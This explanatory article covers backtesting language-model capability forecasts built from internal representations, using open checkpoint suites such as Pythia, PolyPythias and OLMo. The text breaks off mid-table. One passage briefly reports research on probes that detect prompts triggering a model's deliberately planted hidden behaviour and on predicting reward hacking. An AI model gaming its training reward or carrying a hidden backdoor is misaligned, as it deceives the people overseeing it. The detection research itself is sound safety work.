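# Backtesting capability forecasts based on internal representations, using open training checkpoints

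## What it means to backtest a capability forecast

Backtesting a forecast means making it using only the information available at some past date, then scoring it against what happened afterwards. Researchers can backtest forecasts of a language model's capabilities if copies of the model, called checkpoints, were saved during training. They use an early checkpoint to predict what the model will later be able to do, then compare the prediction with the later checkpoints. The prediction can be based on the early checkpoint's test scores or on measurements of its internal representations. How much the internal measurements add is an open question.

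A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. A run repeats this step many thousands of times, and researchers measure its progress in steps or tokens.

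A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints to restart after a crash, and they usually release only the last one. A few publish a whole series, called a checkpoint suite, which lets outsiders backtest forecasts on models they could not afford to train.

Each layer of a model turns every token in a text into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the list to the next layer. These lists are the model's hidden states, or activations. They change with the text, even though the weights within a checkpoint are fixed.

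A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states at one layer for sentences whose tense is known, then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in those states that is high for past-tense sentences and low for others. If the sum also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer holds information about tense in an easily accessible form. Researchers can fit probes at any layer and on any saved checkpoint, so probes are a natural tool for following a model through training, as Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*.

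High probe accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned its training labels instead of detecting anything in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, therefore calls for a control in which a second probe is trained on random labels. A score of 90% on the real labels shows that the probe has found something in the model if the control scores 60%, but means very little if the control scores 85%. Even a sound probe establishes only that the information is present, since later layers may never use it.

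A forecaster can accept that last limitation while the training recipe stays the same, because an indicator has to precede the behaviour but need not cause it. The limitation becomes a problem when the recipe changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, used the overall size of the weights to predict when networks trained on handwritten digits would start to generalise. This worked on ordinary runs, but the typical advance warning fell to zero on runs where Howe had intervened so that weight size no longer tracked generalisation.

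### The parts of a backtest

A backtest needs a cutoff, an indicator, a target behaviour, a baseline and a score.

The cutoff is the point in training after which the forecaster may use no information. It is often hard to respect because the later checkpoints are stored alongside the earlier ones. Even a forecaster who leaves them unopened violates the cutoff if the choice of what to measure depended on them. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually build a "progress measure", an internal quantity that tracks a mechanism as it forms, by working out the finished mechanism at the end of training, deriving a measure from it, and then applying that measure to earlier checkpoints. The early weights are genuine, but a forecaster at the cutoff would not have known to compute that measure. This is look-ahead leakage, and it is one reason Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all existing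 evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective.

The indicator is the number the forecaster computes from the weights or hidden states available at the cutoff, such as a probe's accuracy at one layer. A complete specification includes the layer, the texts and the rule that turns the number into a forecast.

The target behaviour is what the forecast predicts. It can be accuracy on a named test at a later checkpoint, or the emergence time, which is the first point in training when performance passes a stated threshold. The threshold should be an absolute number. Howe at first defined emergence as reaching half of a run's own maximum score, but one outlier late in a public run made this definition fail without any warning. The definition is also a problem for backtests because a run's maximum is unknown until the run ends.

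The baseline is a simple forecast that uses no internal measurements. The simplest baseline predicts that the score will stay at its last known value. A better one extends the recent trend in scores or predicts the score from the loss.

The score compares the two. Let S be the forecast's average error and S_baseline the baseline's error on the same cases. Then

skill score = 1 − S / S_baseline.

A forecast that misses by 6 percentage points where the baseline misses by 8 has a skill score of 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A score of zero means no improvement over the baseline, and a negative score means that the baseline, which doesn't use the model's internal representations, was more accurate. The choice of baseline matters because almost any forecast looks skilful against a sufficiently bad one.

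### Present performance, later performance, larger models

People use internal measurements for three tasks and can easily mistake success at one for success at another. A nowcast estimates what a model can do at its current checkpoint. A within-run forecast predicts what the same model will do after more training. An across-size forecast uses smaller models to predict what a larger one will do.

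A hypothetical training run shows how much a nowcast and a forecast can differ. The target is the model's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers. The indicator is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts from the hidden states whether a column of digits produces a carry, where chance is 0.50. We estimate task accuracy as twice the amount by which probe accuracy exceeds 0.50, a rule taken from an earlier run.

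| Tokens seen (billions) | Probe accuracy | Estimated task accuracy | Actual task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The probe works very well as a nowcast. Suppose someone has the probe reading at 40 billion tokens but has not yet run the addition test. The probe's estimate of 0.40 is off by 0.05, while assuming nothing has changed since 30 billion tokens gives an estimate that is off by 0.32. The skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.32, or about 0.84.

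With the same probe and training run, but a cutoff at 30 billion tokens and a target of 60 billion, the forecaster has three probe readings, all close to chance. A straight line through them reaches 0.53 at 60 billion, which converts to a task accuracy of 0.06. The actual accuracy is 0.85, so the forecast misses by 0.79. A forecast of no change from 0.03 misses by 0.82, so the skill score is about 0.04.

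The probe was bound to fail as a forecast because it tracks behaviour so closely that it moves only when behaviour moves. A leading indicator has to differ from current performance for a while. To be useful for forecasting, the probe would have had to reach, say, 0.72 at 30 billion tokens, while the addition score was still 0.03. The conversion rule would then have given a badly wrong estimate of the current score.

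Forecasting across model sizes requires data from more than one training run, because all the checkpoints from one run are the same size. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, Biderman and co-workers tried both kinds of forecast for memorisation. They predicted whether a model would memorise a particular training passage, using both smaller, fully trained models and partly trained checkpoints of the target model. The survey also describes work by Snell and co-workers, who forecast only across sizes. They fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how far fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence, and extrapolated to models with up to four times the compute.

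### Measures of a forecast

Many indicators work as alarms, warning the forecaster when a number crosses a set level. Lead time is the amount of training between the warning and the event. If the alarm sounds at 30 billion tokens and the model passes the capability threshold at 42 billion, the lead time is 12 billion tokens. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm sounds anyway. If it sounds in 2 of 20 runs that never acquire the ability, the rate is 10%. Judging an alarm requires both figures, because one that sounds at the first step of every run has a long lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never appears. If every ordinary run acquires the ability, researchers have to deliberately train some that don't.

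Spearman correlation measures whether two quantities put the same cases in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If an indicator ranks four runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the ability emerges in them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome receives a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose an indicator gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two runs that acquire an ability, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two that do not. There are four ways to pair a run that acquires the ability with one that does not, and the run that acquires it scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

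Neither measure distinguishes a forecast from a nowcast. Barez and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99 for linear probes that detect which prompts will make a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour misbehave. This is a nowcast, because the probes assess a prompt the model has already been given. The same paper also reports 0.82 for a statistical model on the harder task of predicting future reward hacking, in which a system earns high training reward while the real quality of its answers falls.

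An alarm can accurately rank training runs by when an ability emerges and still give little advance warning. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes initial weights and data order, and tested two alarms for when each model would begin to copy repeated sequences. One alarm monitored an internal component and the other monitored the training loss. For both, the time of the alarm had a Spearman correlation of 0.977 with the time of emergence. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The internal alarm's median lead was 975 steps, while the loss alarm's was only 50, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

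### Why look inside the model

The case for internal indicators rests on evidence from small networks that useful structure can form while performance stays at chance. The idea got its name from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), which trained networks to tell whether the number of ones among a few relevant input bits was odd or even. Performance stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, but other quantities in the network improved gradually throughout training.

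In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language-model-style networks on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and searching a graph. They then fitted linear probes for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. On several tasks, the loss barely changed for a long time and then dropped quickly. While the loss was still flat, the probes already recovered some intermediate results, such as the carry bits in addition, better than they did from an identical network with random weights.

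They also tested whether the networks used this information. Erasing the carry direction from the hidden states of a network that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from under a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random direction did almost nothing. But erasing another early feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference to that network. Many early features also became harder to read after the drop in loss, so a forecaster's indicator can fall just as the ability arrives.

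*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports the timing in a more recent toy case, a network with one hidden layer learning addition modulo 31. Over a window in which training loss varies by less than 8%, the network's accuracy on unseen sums climbs from zero to above 90%. A new readout fitted to the hidden features, using only the training examples, reaches 90% more than 3,000 updates before the network does. The hidden features therefore held information about the coming rise in accuracy, at least in a problem small enough for the researchers to know what to look for.

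### The metric-choice objection

The worry about sudden abilities came from comparisons between model sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the test.

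In their argument, a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, which rises smoothly with scale. If the answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are correct, accuracy is roughly p^L, treating the tokens as independent. For a five-token answer, p = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 3%, p = 0.7 gives 17% and p = 0.9 gives 59%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring therefore turns a steady improvement in p into a late, steep rise in accuracy. The argument requires only that p change smoothly, so it applies to checkpoints of one run as well as to models of different sizes.

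Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into smooth curves, and adding test questions showed that the small models' scores were above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They concluded only that some claimed abilities look like artefacts, and their work does not rule out real jumps.

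Some sharp transitions do seem to occur. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that predictability depends on the metric, citing counterexamples that include modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric can improve while the model learns nothing relevant. It gives the example of two models that each assign the same probabilities whatever the question, yet have Brier scores (a squared-error measure, lower being better) of 1.5 and 0.75. On a four-option test, a model would score 1.5 by always assigning all probability to the first option, and 0.75 by assigning equal probability to all four. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases, but that other sharp transitions appear in continuous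 metrics and in hidden states during single runs.

For a backtest, the objection mainly affects the choice of baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of the correct answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stays at zero, as long as one wrong answer remains slightly more likely. An internal indicator that beats accuracy over that stretch proves very little, because plotting the model's output probabilities would also have shown the improvement. The results of Naidu and colleagues are harder to dismiss this way, since the measure that stayed flat was the loss, which is already continuous. But that loss was averaged over the whole answer. Tracking it digit by digit might have revealed the improvement sooner, so a demanding baseline would include the loss on each digit.

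## The open checkpoint suites and the tests they allow

The backtests a suite allows depend on when the developer saved the weights, how many times it repeated the training run and whether it published the training text. No public suite is strong in every respect. The suites with frequent early checkpoints and repeated runs consist of small models that score at chance on many standard tests. The first public checkpoints of the newer and larger models come after some of the early changes in training are over.

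### Pythia's saved steps

Pythia, a suite from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a common starting point. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and the suite now includes models as small as 14 million. The training text is the Pile, an English collection of about 300 billion tokens. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy without duplicate documents.

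EleutherAI trained every Pythia model for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, according to its model card, *pythia 70m*. It saved 154 checkpoints per model, at step 0 (before any training), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end of training.

If an ability is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, the suite's checkpoints cannot show when it appeared within those 488 steps, or about a billion tokens. This gap is badly placed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000, which is also about when induction heads (components that continue repeated sequences) form.

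Lead times are less certain than dates because both ends are uncertain. Suppose an alarm has not triggered at step 256 but has by step 512, while the ability is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000. The true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to 744 steps. The intervals are even wider later in training, where the 975-step median lead that Howe measured in small models would fit between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints.

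One remedy is to train the model again and save more often. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) is a new 10,000-step run. It has a checkpoint every 50 steps through a period in which the model does worse than chance at working out who receives an object in a sentence with several names. Performance was lowest at step 2,850, which falls between two of the steps that EleutherAI saved in the original run. The new run has its own seed, though, so the same changes may occur at different steps in the original.

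All Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile were given the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI supplies tools for rebuilding that order. A forecaster can therefore count how often a passage had occurred by the cutoff, and this count is a strong baseline for predicting memorisation. But an unusual stretch of text also reaches every model size at the same step, so a change that appears at the same step across sizes is weaker evidence than one that appears at the same step across separately shuffled runs.

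### PolyPythias: ten runs of the same recipe

A single run cannot show how much an emergence time varies by chance. PolyPythias therefore repeats five of the Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) with nine new seeds each. This adds 45 runs to the five that already existed, all with checkpoints saved at the same 154 steps. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data, so these runs alone can't separate the two effects. The training code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so each run sees different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* download page includes the training data for each seed.

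Across eight multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size with different seeds had similar accuracy curves, but their individual answers agreed much less. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning that two runs always agree. For runs of the same size, it reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact of all the models starting with the same wrong default answer.

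Someone forecasting one seed's average accuracy can use the other nine seeds' curves as a baseline. Forecasting which questions a particular run will answer correctly is harder, and internal measurements could improve those forecasts more.

The suite also limits the choice of target. On four of the eight tests, models of every size performed at chance throughout training, so those tests offer no emergence to forecast. All sizes except the largest lost accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so a small model can pass a threshold and later drop back below it. A backtest on these models should state whether a brief crossing counts.

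Two of the 50 runs went wrong, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. On the four tests where the models beat chance, they were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss.

To test whether the weights could be used to detect bad runs early, the researchers computed statistics such as the overall size and spread of the weights at each checkpoint. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of measurements as the result of a system moving between a few unobserved states. In the five-state model, the stable runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs entered one state too early, never made the usual move to the next, and later fell back to earlier states. They left the normal path well before their test scores dropped.

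A linear regression on the number of checkpoints each run spent in each state predicted final accuracy among the ten 410-million-parameter runs with an R² of 0.99. State models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs gave R² values between 0.96 and 0.97 on the 410-million runs, but the one fitted to the 14-million runs gave only 0.18.

These figures describe finished runs, so they don't show forecasting success. The counts cover all of training, and R² measures how well the regression fits the same ten runs that set its coefficients. Since the five counts always add up to 154, only four can vary independently. With a constant, the regression therefore has five adjustable coefficients for ten runs, two of which are extreme. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict the final result from partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction,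 which is 84% of the run and leaves little training to save.

Two failures are also too few to calibrate an alarm. Suppose an alarm sounds in both bad runs and in none of the eight good runs of the same size. The 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would still be 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. No false alarms across all 48 good runs would lower the limit to about 6%, but only if an alarm designed for one size works at the others.

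According to van der Wal and colleagues, Karamcheti and co-workers also published repeated runs, ten of GPT-2 in two sizes, each with 600 intermediate checkpoints. This suite has more checkpoints per run than Pythia but fewer model sizes. Madaan and co-workers trained ten models of 7 billion weights, which would have been much better for testing capabilities, but their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

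### OLMo and the other large suites

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models. OLMo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, and the 7-billion base model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly twenty times as many as a Pythia model. The main difficulty for a backtest is that the public checkpoints start late.

For *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed suites with enough checkpoints around step 1,000, so they chose Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They rejected the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B because it has fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2, and they rejected most of the other suites for similar reasons.

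| Suite | First checkpoint after initialisation | Other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | Step 1 | Doubling to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| PolyPythias, 14M to 410M | Step 1 | Same as Pythia, with ten runs per size |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Step 150 | Several more by step 1,000 |
| OLMo 3 | None before step 1,000 | Run continues through three data stages |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B | Step 2,500 | Sparse previews |
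| TinyLlama | Step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) | Later intermediate checkpoints |
| SmolLM3 | Step 40,000 (94 billion tokens) | Every 40,000 steps |

The LLM360 project's Amber model has 360 checkpoint files numbered 0 to 359. The numbers are not training steps, so the forecaster has to convert them before computing any lead time. Crystal, from the same project, has separate checkpoint series for its training phases and mixes code into its data, which makes it harder to build a single continuous timeline.

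*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probabilities of the correct forms began to rise before about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48, which falls between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. OLMo 3 seemed to follow a similar course later in training, but its checkpoints started too late to show the onset.

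The larger suites are better suited to abilities that appear late in training, but a forecaster should check that the chosen ability appears at all. In one of the same study's tests, the models had to pick the three most dissimilar words from a list of ten. On one example list, OLMo 3 assigned the right answer a higher probability as training progressed, while the smallest and largest Pythia models tested did not. But over 16 lists, neither family showed much preference for dissimilar words.

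### Different labels, identical weights

All of this assumes that each checkpoint file contains the weights from the training step on its label. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, a single-author study of six Pythia sizes, found that some files for the widely used Pythia-2.8B did not, because files with different step labels held the same weights. Before using any weight file, Xun computed its content hash, a short string derived from the file's bytes, and required all the checkpoints of a model to have different hashes. Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a good hash function different files almost never do.

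Two other reports support this. According to Xun, a user reported on EleutherAI's GitHub page (issue 195, March 2026) that the files from step 0 to step 6,300 are identical. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) traces five generations of the model on Hugging Face. The first two have no noticeable faults. In the third, every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from the earlier generations. The standard models in the fourth and fifth are also corrupt, but the versions trained without duplicate documents are intact.

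The fifth generation, named pythia-2.8b, has two faults, depending on the file format. In the single-file formats, every checkpoint holds nearly the same weights, close to the final weights of the deduplicated model. A learning curve from these files would be flat from step 0, and a careful researcher would probably notice. In the format that splits the weights over several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step. A learning curve from these files would look normal but would be the deduplicated model's curve.

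Xun's rule catches the first fault but would miss the second, because the copied checkpoints differ from one another as they should. Catching the second requires comparing hashes between the two models. This is easy because the hosting site records a hash for large files, as EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B page shows for its main weight file. Comparing hashes still misses weights that are nearly identical, such as the fourth generation's standard checkpoints and the deduplicated model's final weights. Li found this match by computing the cosine similarity between all the weights of the two models. It was above 0.99, whereas a sound standard model and its deduplicated counterpart scored about 0.45.

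Li also suspects that the deduplicated 2.8B model was trained on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated one. Li restarted training from the model's step-0 weights on each version and measured how far the results were from the published checkpoints. The standard Pile came closer in every comparison, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the most faithful setup. When Li repeated the experiment on the deduplicated 70M model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The differences are small and none of the reproductions was exact, so Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If Li is right, any comparison of deduplicated models across sizes that includes the 2.8B model has one model trained on different data. Li reports that EleutherAI is now repairing the corrupt files, so a backtest should record the hashes of the files it used as well as their names.

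### When the early checkpoints are missing

When checkpoints from part of training are missing, findings about the rest of training can change. He et al. studied the output matrix, which converts a model's last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They used a shared set of directions, called features, to describe how the matrix developed across 32 checkpoints, and sorted the features by when they were strong. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start of training and much weaker later.

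They then repeated the analysis on the same model, again with 32 checkpoints, but starting at step 256. The early-decaying share fell to 0.02% because, without checkpoints close to initialisation, the method found a different set of features. The sorting rule did not cause the drop, since applying it to the original features while ignoring everything before step 256 still gave 25.4%.

OLMo 2 has very few early-decaying features, but its public checkpoints start at step 150, and He and colleagues conclude that the missing early range may be enough to explain this. The shortage is therefore weak evidence that OLMo 2 learns differently from Pythia. The late start doesn't explain why most OLMo 2 features peaked late in training, because in the Pythia analysis that also started late, 91% of features were strongest at the first checkpoint and never fell below half that strength.

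A forecaster who wants to repeat a Pythia result on OLMo should first restrict the Pythia checkpoints to the range that OLMo covers and check whether the result still holds. Fitting features jointly to the whole run causes look-ahead leakage, so the forecaster must also refit them using only the checkpoints up to the forecast cutoff.

### Many checkpoints, one history

Pythia's 154 checkpoints aren't independent observations, because the weights at step 42,000, for example, are the weights at step 41,000 plus a thousand updates. If an indicator is unusually high at one checkpoint, it will probably be high at the next.

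A standard correction from time-series statistics gives an idea of the damage. Take two unrelated series of n measurements that fluctuate around fixed levels, and let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring measurements in each. For judging the correlation between the two series, the effective number of observations is roughly

n_eff = n(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²).

With 143 evenly spaced checkpoints and ρ = 0.95, the effective sample size n_eff is about 7. The correlation then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.37, compared with 0.08 in the naive calculation. A correlation of 0.5 between an indicator and a test score is therefore less than one and a half standard deviations from zero, rather than the six that the naive calculation gives.

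Learning curves are worse than this, because they climb instead of fluctuating around a level. Any two quantities that rise steadily throughout training have a Spearman correlation of 1, even if one is task accuracy and the other is the number of steps completed. The same caution applies to van der Wal and colleagues' finding that probe-score curves correlate at 0.99 across model sizes. They computed the correlation over all tasks and checkpoints together, and the curves share a broad shape, with most of the improvement between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The result shows that the sizes develop on a similar timetable, but not that a small model's probe scores predict where a larger model will depart from that timetable.

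He et al. tested whether peaks in six measures of change in the output matrix coincided more than chance would allow. To account for dependence, they used circular shifts, moving each measure along the time axis by its own random amount and wrapping the end round to the beginning. They recomputed the overlap for 200 such shifts, which preserve the shape of each curve but break the alignment between them. In the 160-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, the actual overlap was greater than in every shifted version (p = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shifts). In OLMo 2, it was not significantly greater than chance (p = 0.12). The method suits bursts of change better than steadily rising scores, because shifting a rising score creates an artificial drop where the end meets the beginning.

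A single training run provides only one emergence time for a given capability, however its checkpoints are divided. Fitting a rule to randomly chosen checkpoints and testing it on the rest mostly measures how well the rule interpolates between neighbouring checkpoints. A better test uses separate runs for fitting and testing, for example by fitting the rule to five PolyPythias seeds and scoring it on the other five. The result still applies to only one training recipe.

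### Changes in the learning rate and the data

An indicator and its target can also move together because the developer changed something. The most regular change is in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Pythia's learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps, a phase called warm-up, and then falls gradually until training ends.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far their probes' directions rotated between consecutive checkpoints, where 0° means no change and 90° means no resemblance. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000, and declined to around 20° by the end, roughly following the learning rate. A forecaster might therefore mistake smaller updates for the end of learning. Checkpoint spacing may add to the early rise, because the first comparisons are between weights a few steps apart and the later ones are between weights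 at least a thousand steps apart. The learning rate and checkpoint schedules are both known in advance, so they belong in the baseline.

He and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate directly. They trained 31-million-weight models on the same data from the same initial weights, changing only how fast the output matrix learned. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest setting had a loss 2.08 nats (the usual unit of loss) lower than the slowest. By the end of the runs, at 10 billion tokens, the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Extrapolating from the early gap would therefore have greatly overestimated the final difference. Halving the warm-up did not change the typical timing of the matrix's features at the checkpoints they examined. They ran each setting only once, and all the models were very small.

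Pythia has two versions with different learning rate schedules. In the original suite, the learning rate fell to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but stopped at a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. EleutherAI retrained the suite in 2023 so that the rate stops at a tenth of its peak for every size, and added the early checkpoints at the same time. Older results for the two largest models therefore come from runs with a different final learning rate, and anyone reporting a backtest has to state which version they used.

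Changes in the training data can be more abrupt. OLMo 3's training has three stages, which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe as language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and extension to long contexts. If the second stage adds much more mathematics, the output of an arithmetic probe and the arithmetic score may both jump at the boundary. This would raise the correlation between them without showing that the probe could have predicted anything. No one can tell from the weights at a first-stage cutoff what text the developer will choose next. A fair test either keeps the cutoff and the target within one stage or gives the published training plan to both the indicator and the baseline.

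Measuring the effect of a training stage requires models that went through different stages. *EvoLM* provides more than 100 models, each with 1 or 4 billion parameters, that vary in their pretraining, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A forecaster could use them to check whether a relation between an indicator and an ability after one stage still holds after the next.

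Pythia has no planned data stages, but its deduplicated models train on repeated data late in the run. Deduplication shrinks the Pile enough that these models go through it about one and a half times, with the second pass starting at roughly step 95,000. From then on, their training loss partly reflects memorization from the first pass, so a loss-based baseline should use text that the models never trained on.

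## Forecasts from loss and model outputs

An internal indicator has to beat baselines built from the model's loss, test scores and output probabilities. These measurements take little compute, and some of them give good forecasts.

### Three simple baselines

Let y(t) be a model's accuracy after t tokens, t₀ the cutoff and T the later point that the forecast is for. The simplest baseline carries the last value forward:

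ŷ(T) = y(t₀)

This is hard to beat when T is close to the cutoff or when learning has levelled off.

For a longer horizon, the forecaster can extend the trend. Accuracy usually rises more slowly per token as training goes on, so it makes sense to draw the line against the logarithm of the token count:

ŷ(T) = y(t₀) + b · log₁₀(T / t₀)

Here b is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from checkpoints up to the cutoff.

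The third baseline goes through the loss, which tends to follow a smoother curve than accuracy. The forecaster extends the loss curve to get a predicted loss L(T), then converts it into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ŷ(T) = g + (m − g) / (1 + exp(k · (L(T) − L₀)))

In this formula, g is the accuracy of random guessing, m is the highest accuracy the model could reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steep the curve is.

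For a four-option test with g = 0.25, m = 1, k = 5 and L₀ = 2.4, a loss of 2.85 at 10 billion tokens and 2.60 at 100 billion would give accuracies of 0.32 and 0.45. With a cutoff at 100 billion and a target of 1 trillion, carrying the last value forward predicts 0.45 and the log-token line predicts 0.58. If the extended loss curve reaches 2.40 at the target, the sigmoid predicts about 0.63. The sigmoid is steep in this range, so raising the loss forecast by just 0.05, to 2.45, would lower its prediction to 0.58, the same as the line's.

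If the goal is to predict when a capability emerges rather than a score, the matching baseline is an alarm based on the loss, such as the one Howe used.

### How often loss predicts test scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of different sizes. The score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved.

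The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 corpus when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

A forecast within one run avoids this second problem, because the training text and the validation text stay the same for every checkpoint. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. Loss is therefore probably harder to beat as a baseline within a run than you would expect from the 39% figure, at least while the data mix stays the same.

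Some apparent failures also come from too little data. In one set of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores on the yes-or-no test BoolQ showed no trend, but the models covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend appeared in another set with a wider range. Someone who fits a curve to a few neighbouring checkpoints can miss a trend for the same reason.

More elaborate regressions on the loss don't necessarily give reliable forecasts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) predicts 13 benchmark scores from losses on ten validation sets and the model's loss on its own answers. For a 31.2B configuration, the regression favoured a training mix heavy in web text on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. In actual 1.5B training runs, that mix had the worst average of the three candidates. The best mix may change with model size, or the regression may be wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which.

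### Output probabilities on expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution when given one. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built forecasts on this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They run the model once over a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model). At each token, they compare the model's predicted probabilities with the token the expert wrote.

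Suppose the model gives the expert's next token a probability of 0.30 and gives one wrong token 0.35. If the model were writing the solution itself, it would probably go wrong here. But the expert's token ranks second, only 0.05 behind, and a measure based on rank or on this margin records the near miss. Patel and colleagues use ten such measures, including the ordinary loss, the spread of the model's probabilities, and whether the expert's token is among the top one, two, three or five. They average each measure over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution:

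proxy = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ is a weight. Eight weighting schemes emphasise different tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight schemes make 80 proxies, none of which requires access to hidden states.

The paper's most relevant test fits curves to OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and scores their predictions of accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. It compares the proxies with an exponential curve that predicts accuracy from loss and a sigmoid that predicts it from the logarithm of the step count. The errors below are in percentage points.

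| Test | Proxy | Loss | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
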